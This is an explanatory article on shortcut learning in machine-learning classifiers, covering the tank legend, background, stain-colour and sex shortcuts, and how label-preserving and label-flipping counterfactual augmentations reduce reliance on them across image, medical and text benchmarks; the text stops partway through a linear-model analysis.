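# Training on counterfactual augmentations to remove known shortcuts, and the problem of shortcuts nobody anticipated

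## Shortcuts, and the edits meant to remove them

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine-learning systems. A model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, and makes mistakes on data where the two don't occur together. In one family of remedies, developers who know the cue edit copies of the training examples so that it no longer predicts the answer, and train the model on those copies. The usual illustration of the problem is a story about tanks.

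*Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes a version of the story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published in 2008. In it, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks and 100 of plain forest, trained the network on half of each, and kept the rest for testing. The network classified all the test photographs correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

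This story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects decades of retellings, finds no primary source for any of them, and the retellings agree on almost no details. Depending on the version, the events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the cue is clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart printed in 1992, the photos with tanks were the sunny ones.

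The legend probably began with a remark from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, preserved in the discussion thread *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier. A speaker there had shown how a "random net" could detect tanks in a picture, and Fredkin suggested that the net had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever checked. The essay's best candidate for the talk is work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure, and their method reduced the photographs to black-and-white patterns that may have held no information about overall brightness. The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger and that people should warn with real cases instead. Real cases exist, including one that involves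 tanks.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells tanks from trucks. The photographs come from two outings. The photographer took nearly all the tank pictures on the first, under heavy cloud at the edge of a forest, and nearly all the truck pictures on the second, in full sun on open gravel. Each photograph is labeled "tank" or "truck".

The vehicle's tracks, turret and gun determine the label, so they are core features. Forest and dull light don't determine the label, but in these photographs they almost always occur with "tank", and this statistical link is a spurious correlation. A cue with such a link to the label is a shortcut if the link disappears or reverses when the model is used elsewhere. The background and the light are both shortcuts in this example.

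*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. Armies do hide tanks among trees, so even a fair sample of photographs would show the link. Others come from the sampling, as when the photographs with tanks and those without happen to be taken on different days. The survey adds that which features are relevant depends on the task. For a model meant to recognise parking places, the gravel would be the core feature and the turret a distraction.

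Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to make its average error on the unedited training data as low as possible. The model receives pictures and labels but isn't told what makes something a tank, so it can learn any rule that produces the right labels. The shortcut is often easier to learn or less noisy. For example, branches may hide half a turret, while overcast light affects the whole photograph.

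Average accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. If nearly every test photograph of a tank shows a forest, a model that relies on the background scores very well overall but fails on the few tanks on gravel. Researchers therefore sort the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value (tank in forest, tank on gravel, truck in forest, truck on gravel), measure accuracy within each, and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, Waterbirds, which places photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A standard image network with ordinary training reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average and 60.0 per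 cent in the worst group. It also labelled every training image correctly, including those 56, so its perfect training accuracy did not show that it had learned to recognise birds regardless of background.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

Developers ordinarily check a model by setting aside a random part of the data before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. This detects a model that has memorised individual training photographs, but not one that relies on a shortcut. The researchers in the legend took this precaution, and the network passed because the photographs set aside came from the same two outings as the training photographs. The tanks in them stood at the same forest edge under the same cloud, so a model that used only the light would do as well as one that recognised turrets.

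In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could separate them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that position and shape were equally valid solutions in training, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer the one people would choose.

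Telling such rules apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data whose correlations differ from those in training. The vehicle classifier needs one test with tanks on gravel and trucks in the forest, and another with tanks in sunshine and trucks under cloud. Someone has to think of each test, or collect photographs somewhere so different that many correlations no longer hold at the same time.

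A real case involving tanks comes from MSTAR, a public set of radar images from the 1990s that shows ten kinds of military vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. It has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that a modern image network scores 99.1 per cent on the standard test. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still scored 73.3 per cent, where chance is 10 per cent. A network given only the middle of the image, which contained the vehicle, scored 98.5 per cent, so the vehicle was sufficient for a high score but not necessary.

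A model can identify a tank from the surrounding grass because of how the images were collected. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, explain that the training and test images show the vehicles in similar scenes, from different sides and with a two-degree difference in the radar's downward angle. The sites are all flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the vegetation affect the radar echo, and the contrast between vehicle and ground varies from class to class in much the same way in both sets. A model can therefore improve its score on the standard test by recognising the field around the vehicle.

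A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 civilian vehicles in several scenes and an official split that tests on scenes absent from training. Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. Blanking out the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading the network there, but the blanked-out background explains only part of the fall. Shaya kept an 80-pixel-wide square around each vehicle, and a typical vehicle is about 45 pixels wide, so some ground remained in the images. The experiment does not separate the effect of that ground from changes in how the vehicle itself appears to the radar. These benchmark results show that a respected test can be used for decades with the same flaw as in the legend, but they do not fully meet the essay's challenge, which asked for systems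 that failed in use.

### Two kinds of edit

When no differently collected test set exists, edited examples can be used to test for a shortcut. If a classifier's answer changes when only the suspected shortcut changes, the classifier was relying on it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this test to chest X-rays in which the view (the direction from which the image was taken) was correlated with the diagnosis of fluid around the lung. Switching the view with an image generator exposed the classifier's reliance on it. Adding the switched images to the training data then reduced that reliance. Under the strongest bias, the change rate, which is the study's measure of reliance, fell from 0.593 to 0.115. Adding edited copies of training examples that show what each would look like with one property changed is called counterfactual augmentation.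 The property can be a shortcut or a core feature, and each gives the learner different information.

A label-preserving edit changes a suspected shortcut and keeps the label. For the vehicle classifier, a developer who suspects the background cuts a tank out of a forest photograph, pastes it onto a background drawn at random from a pool that includes forest, gravel and perhaps a beach, and keeps the label "tank". The trucks go through the same process with the same pool. The draw must be random because moving every tank to gravel and every truck to the forest would only reverse the correlation. In the edited set, the background no longer predicts the label, so a rule that relies on it makes errors in training, and ordinary training moves the model away from that rule. If the original photographs stay in the training set, the correlation weakens but does not vanish.

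The designer must first know which property is the shortcut, what values it can take, and how to change it without changing the core feature. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies similar edits to text when a trained model is already in use. There too, to neutralise gender as a cue, the designer must know that gender is the cue and be able to rewrite or delete every mention of it. An edit can also change the core feature without anyone noticing. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a theoretical and experimental study of such edits, considers pipelines in which a generative model makes the edits and an automatic validator approves them. A false accept is an edit that the validator passes as label-preserving although it altered the core feature. For example, if an image tool removes a tank's gun and turret along with the branches, the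 picture looks much more like a truck but is still labelled "tank".

A label-flipping edit changes the core feature, and therefore the label, but leaves everything else alone. In the photograph of the tank at the forest edge, the developer replaces the tank with a truck and changes the label to "truck". The original and the edited photograph share the same forest, dull sky and camera, so only the vehicle can explain why their labels differ. If the developer does this for every training photograph, each property that the edits leave alone occurs equally often with both labels, including properties the developer never thought about. In theory, this makes label-flipping the more powerful kind of edit.

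Edits that change the core feature and leave the rest of the image alone don't require a list of shortcuts, but the designer must know what the core feature is, change all of it, and change nothing else. If a tank is replaced with a truck cut from one of the gravel photographs, the sunlight on the truck comes with it, so the lighting changes with the label and still predicts it. Replacing the turret with a cargo bed but leaving the tracks changes too little. Tracks then appear under both labels, which discourages the learner from using them even though they are a good sign of a tank. The editing tool can also add a new shortcut, such as a faint seam around the pasted trucks that the original tanks lack.

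Label-preserving edits deal only with the shortcut they change. A tank moved from the forest to a beach still has the flat grey hull and soft shading of an overcast day, because the cut-out includes the light on the metal, and the trucks still gleam. The light therefore predicts the label as well in the edited set as it did in the original. The background is now a covered shortcut, meaning one that the edits randomise, while the light is an uncovered one. How much the model then relies on the light depends on how strong a cue it is compared with the vehicle's build.

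The developer can add a second edit for the light. Randomly brightening and darkening training images is routine in computer vision, and the essay on the tank legend cites this as one reason a modern network would be unlikely to rely on overall brightness. But changing the brightness doesn't change how hard or soft the shadows are. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with MSTAR. They randomly rescaled the brightness of the ground so that its contrast with the vehicle no longer differed between classes, and the networks relied on the ground less. But the ground's texture remained, and the larger networks kept using it.

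Unlike texture, an unnamed shortcut had not occurred to anyone when the edits were designed. The training data may not reveal it either because, as Alavi notes, the same data can fit two accounts of which feature is the stable one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version of the tank legend in 2011 that illustrates this. In his version, the photographs differed in film development instead of weather. Those with tanks were on one roll and those without were on another, and someone had developed one roll a little darker.

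## Randomising backgrounds, stain colours and recording noise

A background is a fairly easy shortcut to edit, because it occupies its own part of the picture. It is harder to predict whether training a network on pictures with new backgrounds will make it ignore backgrounds altogether, and whether it will also lose something useful. Two groups measured this in 2020 and 2023, with networks that are now old.

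### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train most image classifiers of the time. They merged some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. ImageNet's annotators had already drawn a box around the object in every photograph in ImageNet-9.

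Xiao and colleagues cut out the object with GrabCut, a standard algorithm that separates a foreground from its surroundings. To get an empty background, they filled the hole with repeated copies of the largest strip of the picture outside the object's bounding box. They avoided neural networks that fill holes in pictures, because such a network might have learned that the missing piece of a flower photograph is usually an insect, and would then paint one in.

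They pasted each object onto three kinds of background. In the first set of images, the background came from another photograph of the same class, so a fish still appeared in a fish's usual surroundings. In the second, it came from a randomly chosen class. In the third, it always came from the class after the object's own in the list, so the background was consistently wrong.

The background gap is a network's accuracy on same-class backgrounds minus its accuracy on random-class backgrounds. Both sets of images contain pasted objects, which have rough edges and often keep a rim of their old surroundings. These flaws may lower a network's accuracy, so comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would be misleading. Subtracting one pasted set's score from the other's largely cancels the effect. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 89.9 per cent on same-class backgrounds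 and 75.6 per cent on random ones after training on a larger, unedited version of ImageNet-9, a gap of 14.3 points. Other networks with the same training had gaps of about 13 to 22 points. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet had smaller gaps, between 6 and 14 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why.

These figures are averages over randomly drawn backgrounds. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, 87.5 per cent of the objects had one that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background made the network label up to 52 per cent of non-insect objects "insect".

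### What training on random backgrounds changed

Xiao and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on each version of the data. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of these networks. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Training images | Unedited test images | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
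| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random-class backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next-class backgrounds | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |
| Object on black | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 22.6 |

The background gap was about 20 points after training on unedited images and roughly zero after training on random backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or about 18 according to its full results, and accuracy on next-class backgrounds rose by 22.3 points. With the object missing, the retrained network named the right class about 15 per cent of the time, close to guessing, so the edit had removed nearly all reliance on the background.

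The few points above chance may come from the size of the patch that fills the hole. The size is recognisable and gives a clue to the object, since a primate usually fills more of the frame than an insect. The network trained on objects against black had no backgrounds to learn from, but it still scored about 23 per cent on backgrounds alone, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to patch size.

The results for the network trained on next-class backgrounds support the earlier point that backgrounds must be drawn at random. It scored 78.1 per cent on test images with the same mismatch and 52.3 per cent on ordinary photographs. On backgrounds alone it scored below chance, because it had learned to answer with the class before the one the background came from. Deleting the background did not work either. The network trained on objects against black scored 84.2 per cent on test images of the same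 kind, but on random backgrounds it did worse than the network trained on unedited images. It had seen no backgrounds in training, so it had not learned to ignore them.

Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on unedited photographs by nearly 13 points, from 86.0 to 73.2 per cent. Most of the drop probably comes from the crude cutting and pasting, because the network trained on same-class backgrounds lost 11 points even though its backgrounds still matched the labels. The loss of useful context probably accounts for only about two points. None of the five networks trained on a mixture of edited and unedited photographs, which would be the obvious way to recover some of the accuracy.

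The study's best-known figure, that about 35 per cent of images needed their background, also calls for caution and is better read as an upper estimate. Xiao and colleagues counted an image if the network trained on unedited images classified the full photograph correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. That edit removes the helpful scene, but it also adds a misleading one and leaves marks of the editing. Accuracy had already dropped by 12 points on same-class backgrounds, where the scene was still of the right kind. Only about 3 per cent of images showed the opposite effect, in which the original background led the network to misclassify an object it would have recognised alone.

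Other remedies helped much less. Four times as much training data left the gap almost unchanged. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, which should force a network to use the animal's details, narrowed the gap by 2.3 points. Training for robustness to tiny changes in pixel values did not help.

To make this edit, the designers had to know where the object was, but not which property of the background was the shortcut, whether grass, water or blur, because the paste replaced everything outside the object's outline. The edit did not address shortcuts inside the outline, and training on new backgrounds can even increase a network's reliance on some other shortcut.

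### Keeping the habitat

Replacing the whole background makes sense if it contains no useful information. For ecologists identifying animals in photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph whatever passes, some of the background is useful. The exact arrangement of trees is irrelevant to the species, but the kind of landscape is not, since a wild African elephant is very unlikely to walk through a Guatemalan forest. The animal is also often blurred or half hidden, in which case the habitat may be needed to identify it.

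Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, designed edits for such cases. They treat each camera, hospital or microphone as a domain and test on domains absent from the training data. Some features, such as an animal's shape, don't depend on the domain. Among those that do, some still help in a new domain, such as habitat, and others don't, such as the number of trees in view. A targeted augmentation randomises only the domain-dependent features that don't help in a new domain. Ordinary augmentations, such as flipping a picture, mostly leave both kinds of domain-dependent feature unchanged.

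For the camera traps, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto a random background, but only from cameras that had also photographed the same species. An elephant could move from one savanna camera to another, but not to a camera in Guatemala. This keeps the habitat roughly intact by using species records instead of habitat labels. The design therefore can't protect against background shortcuts for a species that only one camera photographed, because its pictures can only move to other backgrounds from that camera.

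The bird recordings came from nine microphones in the south-western Amazon basin, Hawaii and the north-eastern United States. Gao and colleagues cut each call out of its recording and pasted it into another from the same region, so that the background noise changed but still included the local insects. They also varied the loudness settings artificially.

Pathologists stain tissue slides with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the colour differs between hospitals, so in the training data it correlated with whether a patch of tissue contained a tumour. The edit, which an earlier group had developed for pathology, shifts the colour along the axes of the two dyes and doesn't change the shapes of the cells. The shapes also differ between hospitals, because one of the three training hospitals had many more patients with later-stage cancer, but they are evidence of a tumour at every hospital.

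### Why more photographs from the same cameras do not help

Suppose p numbers describe a camera's background. A few describe the habitat, and the rest describe details such as the number of trees. With fewer than p cameras, the details are enough to tell the cameras apart. A model can then use three trees and a crooked trunk to identify the camera, and use the camera to predict which animals will appear. This rule works on every training camera, no matter how many photographs each one supplies, but it doesn't help with a new camera.

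Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. The quantity to predict is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_hab · μ_hab + noise

where x_obj describes the animal, μ_hab is the camera's true habitat, and each β is a set of weights. The model receives only noisy readings of the habitat and of the irrelevant details. The true values vary between cameras with variance τ², and the readings from one camera scatter around them with variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much more the cameras differ from one another than photographs from a single camera do.

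Randomising the entire background forces the model to ignore it. On new cameras, its expected squared error then exceeds that of the best possible linear model by

C = τ² γ² ‖β_hab‖² / (1 + γ²)

and this excess stays the same however many cameras there are. With plain training on D cameras, where D is smaller than p, the expected excess is at least C × (1 − D/p). For 100 cameras and 505 background features, that is about 80 per cent of C, and it falls only in a straight line as cameras are added. If the edit randomises just the irrelevant details, the model has to learn the effect of the habitat features alone. Once the cameras sufficiently outnumber those few features, the excess is at most of the order of (log D)/D, which soon becomes small.

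The proof assumes unlimited photographs from each camera and an edit that changes exactly the right features. Gao and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in simulations with 5 useful and 500 irrelevant background features. With 100,000 examples, the results followed the theory. With 5,000, targeted edits still did best, but randomising everything now beat plain training when there were few domains.

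### What the targeted edits gained

Gao and colleagues report macro F1 for the camera traps and bird calls, and ordinary accuracy for the tumour slides. The F1 score for a species combines the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct with the share of the species' appearances that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for each species, so a model cannot score well on the common ones alone.

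On new cameras, the targeted edit reached a macro F1 of 36.5, compared with 33.3 for the best competing method and 30.2 for plain training. On new microphones, it reached 37.8, compared with 31.8 for the best competing method and 27.8 for plain training. On slides from new hospitals, its accuracy was 90.5 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for the best competing method. The competing methods in each case included generic augmentations and training methods meant to make a network insensitive to the domain.

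To find out whether the habitat mattered, Gao and colleagues removed the restriction and pasted animals onto backgrounds from all cameras, and bird calls into recordings from all regions. Macro F1 fell by 1.8 points to 34.7 on the animal images and by 4.1 points to 33.7 on the bird recordings. The unrestricted edits still beat plain training by 4.5 and 5.9 points, and also beat the best competing methods. On these two tasks, more than half of the improvement therefore came from breaking the link to irrelevant details, and the rest came from keeping the habitat. They did not run this comparison on the tumour slides.

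Background edits do not always make a model worse on familiar data, as they did for Xiao and colleagues. Here, macro F1 rose from 46.5 to 50.2 on new pictures from the training cameras, and from 70.0 to 75.6 on the training microphones. The pasting differed from theirs in several ways, including the use of whole scenes from real cameras, so the comparison does not show why the results differed.

The gains were smaller when training started from a stronger model. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a very large number of captioned images, reached 96.0 per cent on new hospitals after ordinary further training on the slides, better than the smaller network had managed with the stain edit. Adding the edit brought CLIP to 97.1 per cent. On new cameras, the same-species paste raised its macro F1 only from 43.5 to 45.5. Large-scale pre-training had already solved most of the stain-colour problem,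 but it left much more room for improvement on the camera traps.

### Medical shortcuts that are hard to cut out

The stain edit is about as favourable a case as medicine offers, because the dyes are known, their colours lie on known axes, and shifting the colours does not alter the cells. No such simple operation exists for the chest X-rays described earlier, so the designer has to trust that the image generator changes only the view and not the fluid around the lung.

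The patient's sex is harder still, since it affects the whole image. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways to deal with such a shortcut without editing any pixels. From CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, they selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of pleural effusion, the same fluid around the lung, in 95 per cent of them. They tested on images with the correlation reversed and measured the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Plain training scored 46 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

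The simplest remedy was to show the network the rare combinations more often until sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. This raised the score to 84 per cent. Like a label-preserving edit, it removes the correlation from the training data, but it uses real patients, so it cannot produce a false accept. It does require a record of every patient's sex and at least some examples of each rare combination. If a hospital's data included no women with the disease, there would be no images to repeat, whereas an edit could in principle create them.

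Rebalancing also left more of the shortcut inside the network than one would guess from the score. Müller and Berens tested how well a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the part of the network's internal representation used for diagnosis. It was right 85 per cent of the time after plain training and 67 per cent after rebalancing, where 50 would mean no trace remained. Adding a penalty for statistical dependence between the parts of the representation used for diagnosis and for sex lowered this to 54 per cent, but the score on the reversed test hardly changed, at 85 per cent.

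The penalty made a clearer difference on retinal scans with an artificial shortcut, a faint filter that the researchers applied mostly to scans with the disease. Plain training scored 74 per cent on the reversed test, rebalancing scored 90, and rebalancing with the penalty scored 98. Both rebalancing and the penalty require the designer to name the shortcut and label it in every training image, which takes at least as much knowledge as editing the backgrounds did.

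### Backgrounds and newer models

ResNet-50 is more than ten years old, but newer models trained on far more varied pictures still have a background gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports ImageNet-9 results for three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. All three had learned from the same large collection of captioned web images. A simple classifier added to each encoder and trained on unedited ImageNet-9 scored 89 to 91 per cent on same-class backgrounds and 77 to 80 per cent on random ones. The gaps of 11 to 12 points are not much below ResNet-50's 14.3 points in 2020. Some of the reliance on backgrounds may come from the classifier, which had learned from photographs whose backgrounds matched their labels. Researchers also still use the edited sets to produce this reliance on purpose. For *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility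 in Perturbation Responses* (2026), they took six networks, most of them newer than ResNet-50, and trained them further on the unedited, random, next-class and object-only versions to obtain models that rely on backgrounds to different degrees.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) graded the mismatch between object and background on a scale instead of classing backgrounds as right or wrong. They removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, checked each repaired scene by eye, and inserted other objects that ranged from close relatives of the original to ones entirely unlike it. They measured likeness by how similarly ten existing classifiers represent the two classes. Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as the inserted object became less like the original, by 9 to 19 points across the scale. The decline persisted when they controlled for the object's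 position and size and for visible seams. On empty scenes, six representative models still picked the missing object from ImageNet's thousand classes 13.3 per cent of the time on average.

Most of the backgrounds that hurt recognition were natural scenes, but on some scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. Bersch and colleagues do not know why. They also looked inside a vision transformer, a common type of model that processes an image as a grid of patches. In some of its errors, many individual patches indicated the right object. The correct class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7 per cent of these cases. At least some of the failures therefore occur even though the model has detected the object.

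Relying on backgrounds can also affect which images a model declines to classify. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested CLIP and two similar models on Waterbirds and let them abstain when the margin between their two best-scoring answers was small. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the margin. With the threshold set so that the models answered about 80 per cent of images, they answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the worst-served combination of bird and background than they did overall. An operator who checked only the errors among answered images could miss this.

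Models that converse about pictures have the same weakness, though its size depends on the test. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five such models whether a given object was in a photograph, and compared photographs with and without a typical companion of the object. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised the objects 88.0 per cent of the time with the companion present and 67.6 per cent without it. For Qwen3.5, a small open model from 2026, the figures were 96.9 and 86.4 per cent. The companions also made Qwen3.5 more likely to report an object that was absent, which it did in 6.8 per cent of the scenes with the companion and 0.3 per cent of those without.

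These gaps are not directly comparable to the background gap. Hosseini and colleagues did not edit the photographs, so pictures of a fire hydrant in a warehouse and on a street may differ in more than their surroundings. They also tried many candidate companions for each object and kept the one with the largest effect, which raises the averages, and they warn against using the results to rank models. The five models do not include the most capable systems of 2026. However, the effect went in the same direction in all five, and a comparison with randomly chosen rankings indicated that it was not due to chance.

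Context does not always help these models, even on ordinary pictures. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62 to 71 per cent but lowered InternVL's from 91 to 76 per cent. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that removing the background helps when the object is clearly visible, but that models can find useful hints there when the object is masked. Camera-trap pictures present the same problem when the animal is blurred and the landscape is informative. Randomising every background would therefore suit some models and pictures better than others.

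Hosseini and colleagues tested whether prompts could replace edited training data in three open models, and found that the shortcut persisted. They told the models to concentrate on the object and avoid misleading backgrounds, then gave them lists of suspicious companions, and finally named the strongest companion for each object, which they had identified from the test photographs themselves. LLaVA's recognition rate was originally 91.4 per cent with the companion and 85.2 per cent without it. With the strongest companion named, the figures were 89.6 and 82.7 per cent. The gap also persisted in the other two models. A simple classifier trained only on the output of an image encoder showed a similar bias, so at least part of the problem arises before the language model receives the picture, where a prompt is unlikely to correct it.

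## Rewriting text by hand and by machine

The verdict of a film review is harder to isolate than an animal in a photograph, because it may be spread over adjectives, sarcasm and a star rating. These are mixed with words that reveal the film's genre, which can become a shortcut if the horror films in the training data mostly got bad reviews. In 2019 no software could reliably change a review's verdict and leave everything else alone, so researchers paid people to do it. They asked for edits that flipped the label, which people can make without a list of shortcuts.

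### Reversing the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite film reviews from IMDb so that the opposite label fitted. Workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review. The researchers inspected the results, rejected about 2 per cent, and kept one revised version of each review at random. This gave them 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing, each with a revised counterpart. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

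The workers found many ways to reverse a review's verdict. Some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, or presented a quality as an unmet expectation, changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic".

The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two kinds of classifier labelled correctly. The linear classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text.

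| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

After training on originals alone, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on the revisions. The words "romantic" and "horror" were among its strongest signs of a good and a bad review, respectively. The workers had left such words in place, so in the combined set these words appeared about equally often under both labels and no longer predicted either one. BERT relied less on these cues from the start, perhaps because it had been pretrained on a great deal of text in which they did not hold.

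Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the passages that workers had edited, then trained models on the remaining text. That text was compatible with either label, yet the linear classifier still scored 57.8 per cent on complete reviews. It presumably relied on shortcuts to score above 50 per cent.

The scores on revised reviews somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions, and a model can score higher by learning their habits. Text that nobody edited is a better test. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, the mixture of originals and revisions beat originals alone in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon, from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp and from 79.3 to 82.9 on Twitter, but its accuracy on ordinary IMDb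 reviews fell by 1.7 points. That loss disappeared when originals were plentiful. Adding the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals left BERT's accuracy on originals at 93.2 per cent and raised its accuracy on revisions from 88.3 to 93.9.

### Revising pairs of sentences

The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and often produced a contradiction by negating the premise. This well-known flaw allows a model that sees only the hypothesis to label 69 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with about 35 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

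Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite each pair of premise and hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, once by changing only the hypothesis and once by changing only the premise. This produced four revised versions of each original pair. Other workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9 per cent of the data. That left 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

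BERT, trained on 8,300 original pairs, scored 77.8 per cent on ordinary SNLI but only 44.6 on pairs with a revised premise. Trained on the same number of pairs, most of them revisions, it scored 73.5 per cent on SNLI and 64.6 on the revised premises. The revised premises are hard for a model that ignores the premise, because each hypothesis appears under two labels. Training on 500,000 original pairs raised BERT's score on SNLI to 90.4 per cent, but its 54.3 on the revised premises was still lower than with the smaller, mostly revised set.

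Unlike the review classifiers, these models were not tested on data from outside the project. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman ran that test in 2020 and reported the result in their paper's title, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. The benefits for question answering were also limited. Daniel Khashabi and colleagues found in the same year that edited questions helped only if they were much cheaper to produce than new ones, and another group led by Bowman reported that the two cost about the same.

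### How an incomplete edit can hurt

Joshi and He (2021) summarise these results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* and attribute them to core features that the edits leave in place, like the tracks in the tank example. Suppose the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the label changes from entailment to contradiction. A model that learns from this pair alone will use only the verb and ignore the word "two", although changing "two" to "three" would also have flipped the label.

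They make the argument exact with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core features x_r and the shortcuts x_s are lists of numbers that scatter around means whose sign depends on the label:

x_r given y ~ N(y μ_r, σ_r² I)

x_s given y ~ N(y μ_s, σ_s² I)

The shortcut features x_s may relate to y differently when the model is used elsewhere, while the core features x_r keep the same relation to y. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of all the features, with weights that minimise the average squared error on unlimited data. Nothing in the unedited data distinguishes the two kinds of feature. If all the variances are 1 and μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, plain training gives weights of μ_r/3 to the core features and μ_s/3 to the shortcuts. The robust solution would give μ_r/2 to the core features and 0 to the shortcuts.

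An ideal label-flipping edit adds −2yμ_r to the core features, which moves their mean to that of the opposite class, and leaves the shortcuts unchanged. The shortcuts are then uncorrelated with the label across the originals and edits combined, so a model trained on both gives the shortcuts no weight and recovers the robust solution exactly.

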